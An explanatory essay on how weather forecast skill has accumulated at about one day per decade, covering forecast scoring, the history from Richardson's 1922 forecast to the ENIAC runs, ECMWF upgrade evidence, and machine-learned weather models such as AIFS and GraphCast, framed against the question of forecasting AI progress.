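# Fixed governing equations and steady gains in forecasting: weather and AI compared

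## What is the claim, and how steady have the gains in weather forecasting been?

In numerical weather prediction, forecasters use observations of the air, sea and land to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, and a computer steps that state forward in time. The computer uses governing equations, which are the physical laws that determine how the state of a system changes from one moment to the next. In their 2015 *Nature* review, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet trace the idea to Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes at the start of the twentieth century, when there were no computers and few places kept regular observations. A group at Princeton made the first attempt by electronic computer in 1950. Those runs were hindcasts, which are forecasts of a past period made with only the information available at its start, so they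 could be scored at once. The first real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. Much of the evidence on how good such forecasts have become since then comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states set up in 1975.

Weather forecasts have gained about one day of lead time per decade, where lead time is the gap between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. People have been forecasting the development of artificial intelligence, such as when systems will manage a given kind of work or how fast their abilities will grow, for a much shorter time. If a common explanation for the success of weather forecasting is right, AI forecasters have little hope of matching it.

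### The argument in steps

Written out, the explanation and the lesson for AI run as follows.

1. Forecasters know the laws of the atmosphere.
2. Those laws are constant: they will be the same next year as they were last year.
3. The atmosphere does not respond to forecasts of it.
4. Where all of this holds, an improvement in forecasting stays useful once somebody has made it, and later improvements add to it.
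5. So skill in forecasting the weather could accumulate.
6. The development of AI has no known laws, no constant laws, and does respond to forecasts.
7. So skill in forecasting AI cannot accumulate.

Meteorologists would recognise the opening steps of the argument. Bauer and colleagues describe a success "built upon the application of the classical laws of physics". The mathematician Peter Lynch, in The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, writes that the fundamental equations have not changed in fifty years, while nearly everything around them has. Neither source includes the steps about AI.

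The last step does not follow from the others as they stand. According to step 4, the three conditions are enough for skill to accumulate. Ruling out accumulation for AI requires the stronger claim that skill cannot accumulate without them. The atmosphere meets all three conditions, so the weather record alone cannot show which of them were responsible for the gains or whether any was necessary. Testing that requires cases where only some of the conditions hold.

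A system can meet one of these two conditions without the other. The first, known laws, requires that forecasters can write down the rules the system follows. The second, constant laws, requires that those rules stay the same, whether or not anyone can write them down. The air over Europe obeyed the same physics in 1800 as it does now, but nobody then could have set that physics out in full. Something similar is still true of parts of modern weather models. A single cloud is too small for the grid of a global model, so modellers represent it with a parameterisation, an approximate formula for a process below the grid's scale. Bauer and colleagues attribute the limits of many such formulas to incomplete understanding of the process. A tax code is the opposite case, because an accountant can look up every rule in it without knowing what the rules will be in ten years.

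The third condition, an unresponsive target, means that publishing a forecast does not change the thing forecast. Lynch notes that climate prediction rests on the same mathematical foundations as weather prediction, but that climate change also depends critically on human behaviour. If a projection of severe warming persuades governments to cut emissions, those cuts help to make the projection wrong, even though the laws of physics have not changed. The condition can hold for one target and fail for another in the same storm. According to Bauer and colleagues, forecasters predicted the unusual path of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 eight days ahead. The prediction did not affect the storm's path, but a forecast can change the number of people in its way.

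The climate comparison also brings up a factor missing from the seven steps, which is that weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Bauer and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because centres score their forecasts daily and globally, know exactly where they succeeded and failed, and can test proposed improvements properly. Lynch notes that climate forecasters use the same equations but must wait far longer to find out whether they were right. Fast, frequent scoring is therefore a rival explanation for the accumulation of skill in weather forecasting, or at least a complementary one, and it does not depend on whether the laws are known.

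### How forecasters keep score

Forecast skill is accuracy measured against a simple reference forecast. The reference matters because some forecasts are accurate for free: anyone can predict that January in Oslo will be cold. One common reference is persistence, the forecast that the weather will stay as it is. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, define a skill score against it as

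skill = 100 × (1 − forecast error ÷ persistence error)

where the error is the root-mean-square error: square the misses, average them over the map, and take the square root. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast no better than persistence scores 0.

The other common reference is the seasonal average, or climatology, which is used in the field's best-known score. That score is based on the height of the 500-hectopascal (hPa) pressure surface. Air pressure falls with altitude, from roughly 1,000 hPa at sea level, and reaches 500 hPa at about 5.5 kilometres, though the exact height varies by place and day. A map of these heights shows the large ridges and troughs that steer the weather below. The height is useful to score because it captures the broad flow of the atmosphere without the local effects of hills, coasts and individual showers.

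For every point on the map, forecasters subtract the height that is normal for that place and time of year. What remains is the anomaly. The anomaly correlation coefficient is the correlation across the map between the forecast anomalies and the anomalies that actually occurred, or more exactly those in the "analysis", the centre's best later estimate of what occurred. With f for a forecast anomaly and a for an observed one,

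ACC = Σ(f × a) ÷ √(Σf² × Σa²)

where Σ means a sum over all points. (In practice centres also weight each point by the area it stands for, and commonly subtract the average anomaly first.) The score runs from −1 to +1, and forecasters usually quote it as a percentage. Four invented points are enough to show the working, with all heights in metres:

| Point | Normal height | Observed height | Forecast height | Observed anomaly | Forecast anomaly |
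|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,600 | 5,720 | 5,680 | +120 | +80 |
| B | 5,560 | 5,600 | 5,640 | +40 | +80 |
| C | 5,500 | 5,440 | 5,460 | −60 | −40 |
| D | 5,440 | 5,340 | 5,320 | −100 | −120 |

The products of the paired anomalies are 9,600, 3,200, 2,400 and 12,000, which add up to 27,200. The squared forecast anomalies sum to 28,800 and the squared observed ones to 29,600, and the square root of 28,800 × 29,600 is about 29,200. Dividing 27,200 by 29,200 gives 0.93, or 93%. If the forecast anomalies had instead been +20, +100, −100 and −20, a ridge and a trough of plausible strength in slightly the wrong places, the same calculation would give 58%.

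Those two results fall on either side of the conventional thresholds. Bauer and colleagues treat a forecast as useful above 60% and highly accurate above 80%. According to ECMWF's user guide, below 60% the forecast positions of highs, lows and similar features no longer have value to a forecaster. Because the score is a correlation, it measures the pattern of the anomalies but not their size, so halving every forecast anomaly in the table would still give 93%. This is one reason centres also publish the root-mean-square error.

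Forecasters convert a percentage score into days by choosing a threshold and measuring how far ahead the forecast stays above it. ECMWF's main headline score for its single best forecast is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation drops below 80%. The conversion helps because percentages have little room to rise as they approach 100%. A three-day forecast now scores around 97%, according to Voronoi's *The Rising Accuracy of Weather Forecasts*, so it can improve by only about three more points.

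### One day per decade

Bauer and colleagues reported in 2015, using curves that begin in 1981, that skill at ranges of 3 to 10 days had been rising by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Lynch wrote that predictions more than one day ahead had been of doubtful use half a century before, and that a one-week forecast had become about as good as a typical three-day forecast in 1980. By Voronoi's account, five-day forecasts passed the 80% mark by the early 2000s and seven-day forecasts are reaching it now. That is a gain of two days in about two decades, which roughly matches the rate Bauer and colleagues reported. Ten-day forecasts have not yet reached 80%.

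Average gains can hide large differences, most clearly between the two hemispheres. In the 1980s, forecasts were much worse for the southern hemisphere than for the northern. The two converged after 1999, when forecasting centres learned to use satellite data properly, and skill is now nearly equal. Southern forecasts must therefore have improved faster than northern ones for years, and some of the global gain came from closing that gap, which can happen only once.

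The figure also depends on which forecast is scored. Besides a single forecast, centres run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and average them. In the year to June 2024, according to ECMWF's guide, the ensemble mean for the 500 hPa surface scored the same on day 9 as an individual member did on day 7. Averaging extended the forecast range by nearly two days, equivalent to about twenty years of progress at the usual pace. The single control forecast typically fell to 60% around day 8 or 9, and the ensemble mean around day 10.

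### The scores of 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence fits the claim of steady gains less well. Haiden and colleagues found that results on the main headline score, the 80% lead time, were "consistently high" in the year to mid-2025 but showed no clear signal of improvement. They say that year-to-year swings in how predictable the weather is mask the trend, and that the single forecast has improved somewhat less than the ensemble. The masking is plausible because one day per decade is only about two and a half hours per year, and a run of unusually settled or unsettled months can hide a gain that small.

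Other measures from the same evaluation did improve. The average error of the six-day forecast reached its lowest value so far in both hemispheres. In the south, this was probably partly because the weather was easier to predict, since persistence forecasts, which assume the weather won't change, also did better there. In the north, the error fell even though persistence forecasts did worse, which is stronger evidence of a real gain. The share of large errors in five-day ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground has dropped from about 7% to 3% over twenty years.

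ECMWF compares its operational forecasts with forecasts from ERA5 to separate better forecasting from easier weather. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with one modern physics-based model. Because that model stays fixed, any change in its scores must come from the weather or the observations. Relative to ERA5, the five-day ensemble forecast performed better than ever before. The three-day error in the position of tropical cyclones also fell to a record low of just under 150 km, but the forecasts' margin over ERA5 has barely changed for several years, so Haiden and colleagues attribute the low partly to a more predictable season.

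Progress is also uneven, with some years bringing far larger gains than others. In November 2024 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, and Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, call the result the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The centre's Technical Advisory Committee, whose assessment appears beside theirs, was slightly less positive, saying an upgrade after 2011 had brought a comparable improvement. The 2024 upgrade improved rain forecasts by only 0.5 to 1% and hardly changed scores for cloud cover.

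The next upgrade went live at ECMWF on 12 May 2026, after mixed results in testing. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) found in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground, humidity and cloud improved by 1 to 5%. Temperature forecasts in the tropics got worse by a similar amount, and forecasts of wind speed and precipitation by 1 to 3%, partly because the developers had narrowed a spread of forecasts that had grown too wide. These scores are for the physics-based system, which machine-learned models now beat on most measures, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

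The pace has been steady over decades and uneven over shorter periods. Bauer, interviewed for ECMWF's *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, credited steady improvements in several areas rather than a few big discoveries, and the long-term curves support this. But those curves measure forecasts of the large-scale flow outside the tropics, and not everyone elsewhere has shared in the gains. Our World in Data cites work by Manuel Linsenmeier and Jeffrey Shrader which found that forecasts for tomorrow in some poor countries are worse than week-ahead forecasts in a rich country, although the same physics applies in both.

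Gains in lead time also have a limit, because small errors in the estimate of the starting state grow during a forecast until they spoil it. Theoretical studies, as Lynch summarises them, put this limit at two weeks or a little longer for day-to-day forecasts in the middle latitudes.

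## How do fixed equations let improvements in weather forecasting add up?

Meteorologists had the governing equations long before they could forecast with them. Lynch writes in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling* that nineteenth-century work on thermodynamics completed the set of principles that govern the flow of air. Nobody computed a useful forecast from them until 1950.

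### The equations and one step forward

The basic description of the atmosphere has seven quantities at each point: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions. Solving for them takes seven equations, which come from five laws because the law of momentum gives one equation for each direction.

| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Dv/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω×v + g + F | Pressure differences push air towards low pressure, the Earth's rotation turns it, gravity pulls it down and friction slows it |
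| Conservation of mass | Dρ/Dt = −ρ∇·v | Air that spreads out becomes less dense |
| First law of thermodynamics | cₚ DT/Dt = (1/ρ)Dp/Dt + Q | Compression and heating warm the air, and expansion cools it |
| Ideal gas law | p = ρRT | Pressure rises with density and with temperature |
| Conservation of water | Dq/Dt = E − C | Air gains vapour by evaporation and loses it by condensation |

Here v is the wind, ρ density, p pressure, T temperature and q humidity. Ω is the Earth's rotation, g gravity, F friction and Q heating, while R and cₚ are measured constants of air. D/Dt is the rate of change within one parcel of air as it travels. ∇p is how steeply pressure changes from place to place, and ∇·v is how fast the wind spreads apart.

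Most of these equations give rates of change. To turn rates into a forecast, the computer multiplies each one by a short interval and adds the result to the present value:

new value = present value + rate of change × time step

It then works out new rates from the new values and repeats the sum until it reaches the day in question.

One step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a west wind of 10 metres per second blows over a town where the temperature is 10 °C, and the air gets colder towards the west by 1 K (the same size as one degree Celsius) every 100 km. Nothing heats or compresses the air, so each parcel keeps its temperature. The town cools all the same, because the wind keeps replacing its air with colder air from upwind. At a fixed place the rate of change is

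∂T/∂t = −u × ∂T/∂x

where u is the wind speed and ∂T/∂x the temperature gradient. The gradient is 1 K divided by 100,000 m, or 0.00001 K per metre. Multiplying by 10 m/s gives a cooling of 0.0001 K per second, and 3,600 seconds of that come to 0.36 K. In an hour the town will be at 9.64 °C.

Repeating that step 24 times would cool the town by 8.6 K, but a model would not repeat it unchanged, because the wind shifts with the pressure pattern and also alters itself by carrying its own momentum along. Lynch notes that forecasters before computers could extrapolate a constant wind, but no human forecaster can work out these changes by intuition.

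The time step must also be short. In an hour the air in the example travels 36 km, less than the 100 km between grid points. In a four-hour step it would travel 144 km, past the neighbouring point, and errors would grow from one step to the next. Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy published this limit in 1928. It depends on the fastest motion that the equations allow, which includes gravity waves. These are ripples in the air, like those on a pond, and can travel at about 300 m/s. On a 100 km grid they restrict the step to less than six minutes.

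### Richardson's forecast

The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe recognised by about 1890 that meteorology was essentially hydrodynamics and thermodynamics applied to the air, and in 1901 he proposed a mathematical method of forecasting. In 1904 the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes set out the two steps that forecasters still follow, which are to estimate the present state of the atmosphere and then calculate how it changes. Mathematicians call this an initial value problem. Bjerknes listed seven variables and seven equations. The list was nearly right, but it included the second law of thermodynamics instead of the conservation of water. He could not solve the equations numerically, so he worked with charts.

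Working forecasters of the time did not use equations. Britain's Meteorological Office kept an index of old weather maps sorted by type. A forecaster looked for past maps that resembled today's and assumed the weather would develop as it had before. This method relied on the laws being constant, but forecasters did not have to know them. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who joined the office in 1913, distrusted the method. He argued that astronomers do not predict the planets by looking up earlier arrangements, because no arrangement ever occurs twice, and he saw no reason to expect weather maps to repeat either.

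Richardson wanted to calculate instead. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922) he worked through one example by hand for two points in central Europe, using the fullest observations he could find. He calculated that the surface pressure would rise by 145 hPa in six hours, when in fact it had hardly changed. For comparison, the pressure at the centre of a violent hurricane is about 100 hPa lower than in ordinary fine weather.

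Richardson's error came from his starting data. Lynch confirmed this with a computer model that used Richardson's grid and equations and left out only minor processes. With Richardson's starting data, the model again produced a pressure change of 145 hPa. Lynch then adjusted the data so that the winds and pressures balanced each other, as they nearly do in the real atmosphere, and the same equations gave a change of less than 1 hPa. Richardson's time step, which is often blamed, did exceed the limit, according to American Scientist, but it cannot have caused the error, because he stopped after a single step and the error had no chance to grow.

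Richardson blamed errors in his starting winds, which was nearly right. According to Lynch, the mismatch between winds and pressures set off large, fast gravity waves, and Richardson extended the initial rate of change over six hours, although it would have reversed long before then. This is like predicting the tide by measuring how fast the sea rises as a single wave comes in and assuming it will keep rising at that rate.

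Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, adds that the Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had shown in 1904 that predicting pressure from the conservation of mass was bound to fail. Small errors in the wind produce large errors in the predicted pressure. Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it falls when more air leaves a column than enters it. Suppose that, at every height, the wind leaving a 100 km stretch is 1 m/s faster than the wind entering it. The column then loses one part in 100,000 of its air every second. Surface pressure is about 1,000 hPa, so it falls by 0.01 hPa per second, or 216 hPa in six hours. An average error of two-thirds of a metre per second in that difference is enough to account for Richardson's 145 hPa, and nobody in his day could measure winds that precisely at every height.

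Richardson's forecast was far less accurate than a prediction of no change would have been, even though the laws he used were known and constant and the weather does not respond to forecasts. Correct laws gave his forecast no skill because a forecast also needs a starting state that is accurate and consistent enough.

### The forecasts of 1950

The meteorologist Jule Charney found a way round the gravity waves. He simplified the equations so that the waves dropped out of them altogether, which removed the main source of Richardson's trouble and allowed a longer time step. In the version that his group at Princeton ran in 1950, described by Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, only one equation remains:

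D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. Each parcel keeps its total spin as it moves. The equation covers a single level of the atmosphere and omits heating and moisture. Most meteorologists thought it too idealised to produce an accurate forecast.

Five meteorologists spent 33 days and nights with ENIAC, an early electronic computer at a US Army site in Maryland, and punched about 100,000 cards. They made four 24-hour forecasts on a grid of 19 by 16 points, starting from days in January and February 1949. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute. The team compared the results with the real weather by eye. More than half a century later, Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated the four runs from a modern reanalysis and scored them properly against persistence, the assumption that the weather stays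 the same.

| Start of forecast (1949) | Average error, forecast | Average error, persistence | S1, forecast | S1, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 m | 95 m | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 m | 115 m | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 m | 89 m | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 m | 81 m | 39 | 50 |

The average error is the root-mean-square error in the height of the 500 hPa surface. S1 measures the error in the gradients of that surface, which drive the wind, and a lower score is better. Persistence had the lower root-mean-square error in three of the four cases, two of them by a narrow margin. The computer had the better S1 score in all four, though by only one point in the first. Richardson, near the end of his life, asked his wife Dorothy to judge the published maps, and she found the computer slightly better on average. He called the results "an enormous scientific advance"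 over his own.

The first successful forecasts came from a cruder description of the atmosphere than the one that had failed in 1922, and making the description more realistic did not help at first. The Princeton group tried models with two and three levels on a severe storm that had struck the eastern United States at Thanksgiving 1950, and after some tuning the models reproduced it well. That success turned out to be something of a fluke. In wider use the multi-level models did consistently worse than the single equation, which American forecasters relied on when they began regular operations in 1958.

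Forecasters needed better starting data and faster computers before they could use the fuller equations. Germany's weather service began using them for routine forecasts in 1966. The US centre followed in June that year with a six-level model, and the S1 score of its one-day forecasts immediately improved by about five points. In 1972 Britain's Met Office introduced a ten-level model that treated processes such as cloud and rain in detail, and this model produced the office's first useful precipitation forecasts.

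### What stays fixed and what modellers change

The conservation laws in the table are the fixed equations. Lynch describes today's forecasting programs as remarkably similar to Richardson's scheme. An early American climate model, from 1967, calculated vertical motion with an equation Richardson had derived.

Modellers change much of what surrounds those laws. ECMWF refined the grid of its main forecast from 40 km to 25 km in 2006, then to 16 km in 2010, and it had reached 9 km by 2020. Modellers also replace the numerical methods that solve the equations, the observations that feed them and the way they represent uncertainty. According to ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions*, the November 2024 upgrade added thermometer readings from two metres above the ground to help set the starting state, and introduced a new scheme for uncertainty in the model itself.

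Parameterisations fall between the fixed laws and the changing machinery. They supply the terms F, Q, E and C in the table. Take the heat that passes from a warm sea into cooler air. Eddies a few metres across carry most of it, far below any global grid, so modellers use a formula of this kind:

heat flow = ρ × cₚ × K × wind speed × (sea temperature − air temperature)

With an air density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre, a specific heat cₚ of 1,004 joules per kilogram per degree, a transfer coefficient K of 0.001, a wind of 10 m/s and a sea 2 degrees warmer than the air, the heat flow from sea to air is about 24 watts per square metre. That would warm the lowest kilometre of air by about 0.07 degrees an hour. Conservation of energy guarantees that the air gains the heat the sea loses, but K has to be measured at sea, and modellers can adjust such numbers within the range the measurements allow.

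Bauer and colleagues distinguish parameterisations by how much they depend on the grid. The formulas for radiation and cloud droplet growth rest on small-scale physics and are much the same in coarse and fine models. Those for deep convection, the towering clouds of thunderstorms, depend critically on the size of the grid box, because a storm fills only a small part of it. A convection formula that works on one grid can therefore fail on a finer one. Modellers had to allow for this for years, but essentially the same formulas now work on grids from 10 to 100 km, which Bauer and colleagues consider a fundamental breakthrough.

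Tuned numbers can also hide faults elsewhere in a model. Many early climate models that joined an ocean to an atmosphere produced a realistic climate only when their builders added artificial flows of heat and moisture at the sea surface. A later British model, HadCM3, did not need these flows, and its finer ocean grid was a major reason. The added flows had been making up for ocean currents that the coarse grid could not represent.

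A formula fitted for one grid may not hold on another, which complicates the claim that weather forecasting rests on constant laws. But modellers change the grid, while the eddies over the sea behave as they always did. So when a formula stops working, the cause is in the model, where modellers can look for it.

### How forecasters make a gain and keep it

Improvements often start with a bad forecast. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe, valid on 15 February 2014, that misplaced a large wave in the upper winds. Researchers traced the wave back to the tropical eastern Pacific, where few instruments measure the upper winds and even one-day forecasts had very large errors. To test whether the error came from there, they reran the forecast and, in that area alone, kept pulling the model towards what had really happened. The error over Europe six days later fell by about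 half. The known laws helped because they describe how errors spread through the atmosphere, so researchers could trace this one back.

When developers suspect a fault in the forecasting system, they propose a change, which has to pass several tests. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) describes the procedure at ECMWF. Developers test each change by itself, and sometimes together with a few others. They then merge the accepted changes into a new version of the whole system and run it beside the existing one for several weeks or months, so that both forecast the same weather. If the new version does better, it usually goes straight into use.

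Simmons and Hollingsworth checked whether the gains measured in these trials also appeared in daily use. They compared the trial results for nine new versions, introduced between November 1997 and November 2000, with the fall in the error of the one-day forecast.

| Error in the height of the 500 hPa surface | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| One-day forecast, year to August 1997 | 13.4 m | 19.7 m |
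| Sum of the gains in the nine trials | 4.7 m | 9.1 m |
| Actual fall by the year to August 2001 | 4.3 m | 9.0 m |

Forecasters measured the gain from each version separately, and together the gains account for nearly all of the improvement over those four years. This is direct evidence that skill accumulated over that period. One of the nine versions made northern forecasts worse by 0.1 m, and the rest either helped or made no difference. The largest single gain, 1.5 m in the north and 2.3 m in the south, came in October 1999 from a set of changes that included more model levels near the ground and a better treatment of clouds.

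It is weaker evidence for longer forecasts. Trial results at longer ranges vary a great deal from month to month, and Simmons and Hollingsworth suspected that an unusually quiet northern winter in 2000/01 had made them look better. They also found that errors were growing faster within each forecast than they used to. The small difference between two forecasts started a day apart doubled sooner in the newer models. This faster growth cancelled some of the accuracy gained at the start of a forecast, and between 1981 and 1994 forecasts beyond the first few days improved less than the better starts would suggest. By 2001 the starts had improved enough to lower southern errors at every range out to ten days despite the faster growth.

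A gain also spreads from one component to others through data assimilation, the method by which forecasters estimate the starting state. They take a short forecast from a few hours earlier and correct it with new observations, giving each a weight according to its accuracy. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the 500 hPa surface at 5,600 m with a typical error of 8 m, and a balloon measures 5,620 m with a typical error of 10 m. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the balloon is

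8² ÷ (8² + 10²) = 0.39

which gives an estimate of 5,608 m. Its typical error is about 6 m, better than the forecast or the balloon alone. If a better model cuts the error of the short forecast from 8 m to 6 m, the error of the estimate falls to about 5 m with no new instruments, and the next forecast starts from there. Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated the errors of ECMWF's real starting states in 2001 at roughly 5 to 8 m, which is below the typical error of a balloon.

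Forecasters can keep their gains because past weather remains a valid test of new methods. When Lynch recreated the 1950 forecasts, he also tried a variant of the equation that restores a small term Charney's group had left out. It cut the average error in all four cases, by 5 to 10 m. A method devised after 1949 can be tested on the weather of January 1949 because the air obeyed the same laws then. Later researchers also used a modern system to forecast the Thanksgiving storm of 1950 accurately four days ahead. The early multi-level models had succeeded on that storm by luck. Because these hindcasts rely on the laws staying the same, they would be just as fair a test of a method whose author didn't know the laws.

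Forecasting centres also share improvements. ECMWF developed its use of satellite data jointly with Météo-France, the Met Office and the US and Australian services. The Met Office's 2001 forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were worse than ECMWF's that year, but much better than ECMWF's from 1997.

### Where the gains came from

The cleanest way to separate the effect of better observations from that of better forecasting systems is to run a frozen system on the weather of many years, as ECMWF now does with ERA5. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe et al., 2013) used the system behind ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5, which runs a 2006 version of the ECMWF model on an 80 km grid. From 2001 the anomaly correlation of its six-day northern forecasts rose by about 1.5 points per decade, most likely because the observing network had improved. The operational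 forecasts, which included every upgrade, gained about 7.5 points per decade. On these figures, about a fifth of the improvement came from better observations and the rest from changes to the model and to data assimilation. This probably understates the contribution of observations somewhat, because a frozen system can make little use of instruments that its designers did not plan for.

Thorpe had a practical reason for the comparison. ECMWF's northern score had stopped rising at the end of 2009 and stayed flat for three years, even though every upgrade had passed its trials. The explanation lies partly in the score. When a model's anomalies are about as large as the real ones,

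anomaly correlation ≈ 1 − error² ÷ (2 × activity²)

where activity is the typical size of the departures from normal. With an error of 53 m and an activity of 94 m, which were typical recent values, the formula gives 84%. If activity rises to 100 m and the error stays the same, it gives 86%. A spell of large, persistent highs and lows can thus add as much to the score as two or three years of ordinary progress. Such a spell occurred between 2009 and 2011, and it lifted the frozen system's score as well. The scores afterwards looked flat because they started from an artificial peak. The average error of the operational forecasts mostly kept falling, and their lead over the frozen system grew. Daily scoring alone would have misled the forecasters here, and the fixed reference corrected it.

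Simmons and Hollingsworth reported an earlier comparison of this kind for the weather of 1989. The forecasts issued that year had one-day errors of 14.7 m in the north and 22.0 m in the south. Re-forecasting the year with a system from the mid-1990s gave almost the same errors, 14.4 m and 22.0 m. A system from about 2000 reduced them to 12.8 m and 16.5 m, even though it used a coarser grid and a simpler data assimilation method than ECMWF's daily forecasts did by then. This reduction was about a third of the total northern improvement between 1989 and 2001 and about half of the southern. The rest came mostly from the finer grid, the newer assimilation method and additional observations, though the weather of the two years also differed.

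Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, divided up thirty years of progress with the help of ERA-Interim and a simple formula for how errors grow. In one common version,

dE/dt = (a × E + S) × (1 − E ÷ E∞)

where E is the error, a is the rate at which errors feed on themselves, S is the extra error that the model's own faults add, and E∞ is the level at which the forecast is no better than a random weather map. A better starting state lowers E at the beginning, and a better model lowers S, so curves fitted to successive years show which of the two was changing. Källén and Magnusson attribute most of the improvement to the model, through finer grids and better physics, with a large contribution from the starting state around the year 2000. Additional observations mattered less, though they caution that ERA-Interim covers only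 the satellite era and that their results apply to the middle levels of the atmosphere outside the tropics. A study that began before weather satellites might well rank observations higher, particularly for the southern hemisphere.

None of these studies estimates computing's contribution separately, because computing works through the other sources of improvement by allowing finer grids and heavier data assimilation. Halving the grid spacing in both horizontal directions quadruples the number of points, and the limit on the time step then doubles the number of steps, so the calculation becomes eight times as large. By Lynch's reckoning, ECMWF's computers of the mid-2000s were about ten billion times as fast as ENIAC, an average increase of a hundredfold per decade over the half-century between them. Each extra day of lead time has therefore come with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing,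 on top of new satellites and decades of research. Because the equations are fixed, a finer grid solves the same laws more exactly, so modellers had good reason to expect a better forecast before they spent money on more computing.

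## Do AI weather models show that the equations need not be known?

Since about 2022, several groups have built global weather models that contain none of the governing equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System) are neural networks, very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A computer changes the weights until the formula reproduces examples of past weather. If such models forecast as well as physics-based ones, it may be enough that the laws stay the same, even if forecasters don't know them.

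### How a learned model makes a forecast

A fit to data can do the work of an equation. In the earlier example, a west wind of 10 m/s cooled a town from 10 °C to 9.64 °C in an hour, because the air 100 km to the west was at 9 °C. Suppose a statistician who has never seen the equation has thousands of hourly records from the town and from a station 100 km upwind, all from hours with that same wind. If temperature changes evenly between the two places, the best fit to the records is

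temperature in an hour = 0.64 × town now + 0.36 × upwind station now

which again gives 9.64 °C. The 0.36 is the share of the 100 km that the wind covers in an hour, and the statistician got it from temperatures alone. In a wind of 20 m/s the weights would be 0.28 and 0.72, so a useful formula needs weights that vary with the wind. A neural network can fit a great many relations of this kind at once.

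AIFS does this for the whole globe. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model takes in the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state holds the wind, temperature, humidity and height of 13 pressure levels, along with surface conditions, on a grid of about a quarter of a degree. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds the output back in as the new present state. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

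ECMWF trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model made six-hour forecasts from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. ECMWF adjusted the weights 260,000 times, using 16 examples each time, to reduce the squared error between the forecasts and the ERA5 data for six hours later. In the second stage, ECMWF trained the model to forecast from its own output, for one step at first and eventually twelve, and compared the results with its operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. Training took about three days.

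Nothing in this procedure enforces the laws of physics. An earlier version of AIFS forecast negative rainfall in places. It also forecast more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising columns of air, than total rain, which includes it. Moldovan and colleagues corrected both faults by adding a final layer to the network that sets negative rainfall to zero and keeps convective rain between zero and the total. Rain forecasts improved substantially, so a little physical knowledge helped even here. The developers did not impose conservation of mass or energy.

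### Skill against the physics-based system

The learned models' lead over ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) varies with the range and type of forecast. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, for 708 starting times in 2022. All four models started from the same analyses. One day ahead, HRES had slightly smaller errors in temperature and wind than the others. At longer ranges, Microsoft's Aurora gave the best temperature forecasts, followed by GraphCast, and Pangu-Weather was generally the weakest of the four.

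The lead is clearer for ensembles. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, produces an ensemble by turning random noise into successive possible states of the atmosphere, while Google's newer WeatherNext 2 makes random changes to its network. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared both with ECMWF's ensemble on land temperatures in 2022, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast probability and outcome over every temperature threshold. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 25% and GenCast by 17%. A routine statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved it by 14%. Many weather services apply such corrections before they issue a forecast, so the learned models' practical advantage is smaller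 than the comparison with the uncorrected ensemble suggests.

### The physics in the training data

A defender of known laws can reply that the training data still depend on the equations, because ERA5 relies on a physics-based model. Where instruments are few, ERA5's values depend heavily on that model. Most learned models also start their forecasts from an analysis produced by a physics-based system. AIFS therefore depends on the equations both in training and at the start of every forecast.

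The dependence is visible in the scores, because learned models inherit the biases of their training data. Wessel and colleagues tested a version of GenCast trained on ERA5 alone. It came last of all the models when scored against ECMWF's operational analyses, but clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5. The two data sets describe the same weather, but they differ because different versions of the IFS, at different resolutions, helped produce them.

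But a model that only copied the physics-based system could not forecast better than it. Learned models probably can because observations correct the reanalysis data they train on. A free-running forecast drifts away from the real atmosphere, whereas observations pull a reanalysis back every few hours, so the change from one reanalysis state to the next stays closer to what the air did. The equations made the training data complete and regular, and the observations added information about errors in the equations as modellers had coded them.

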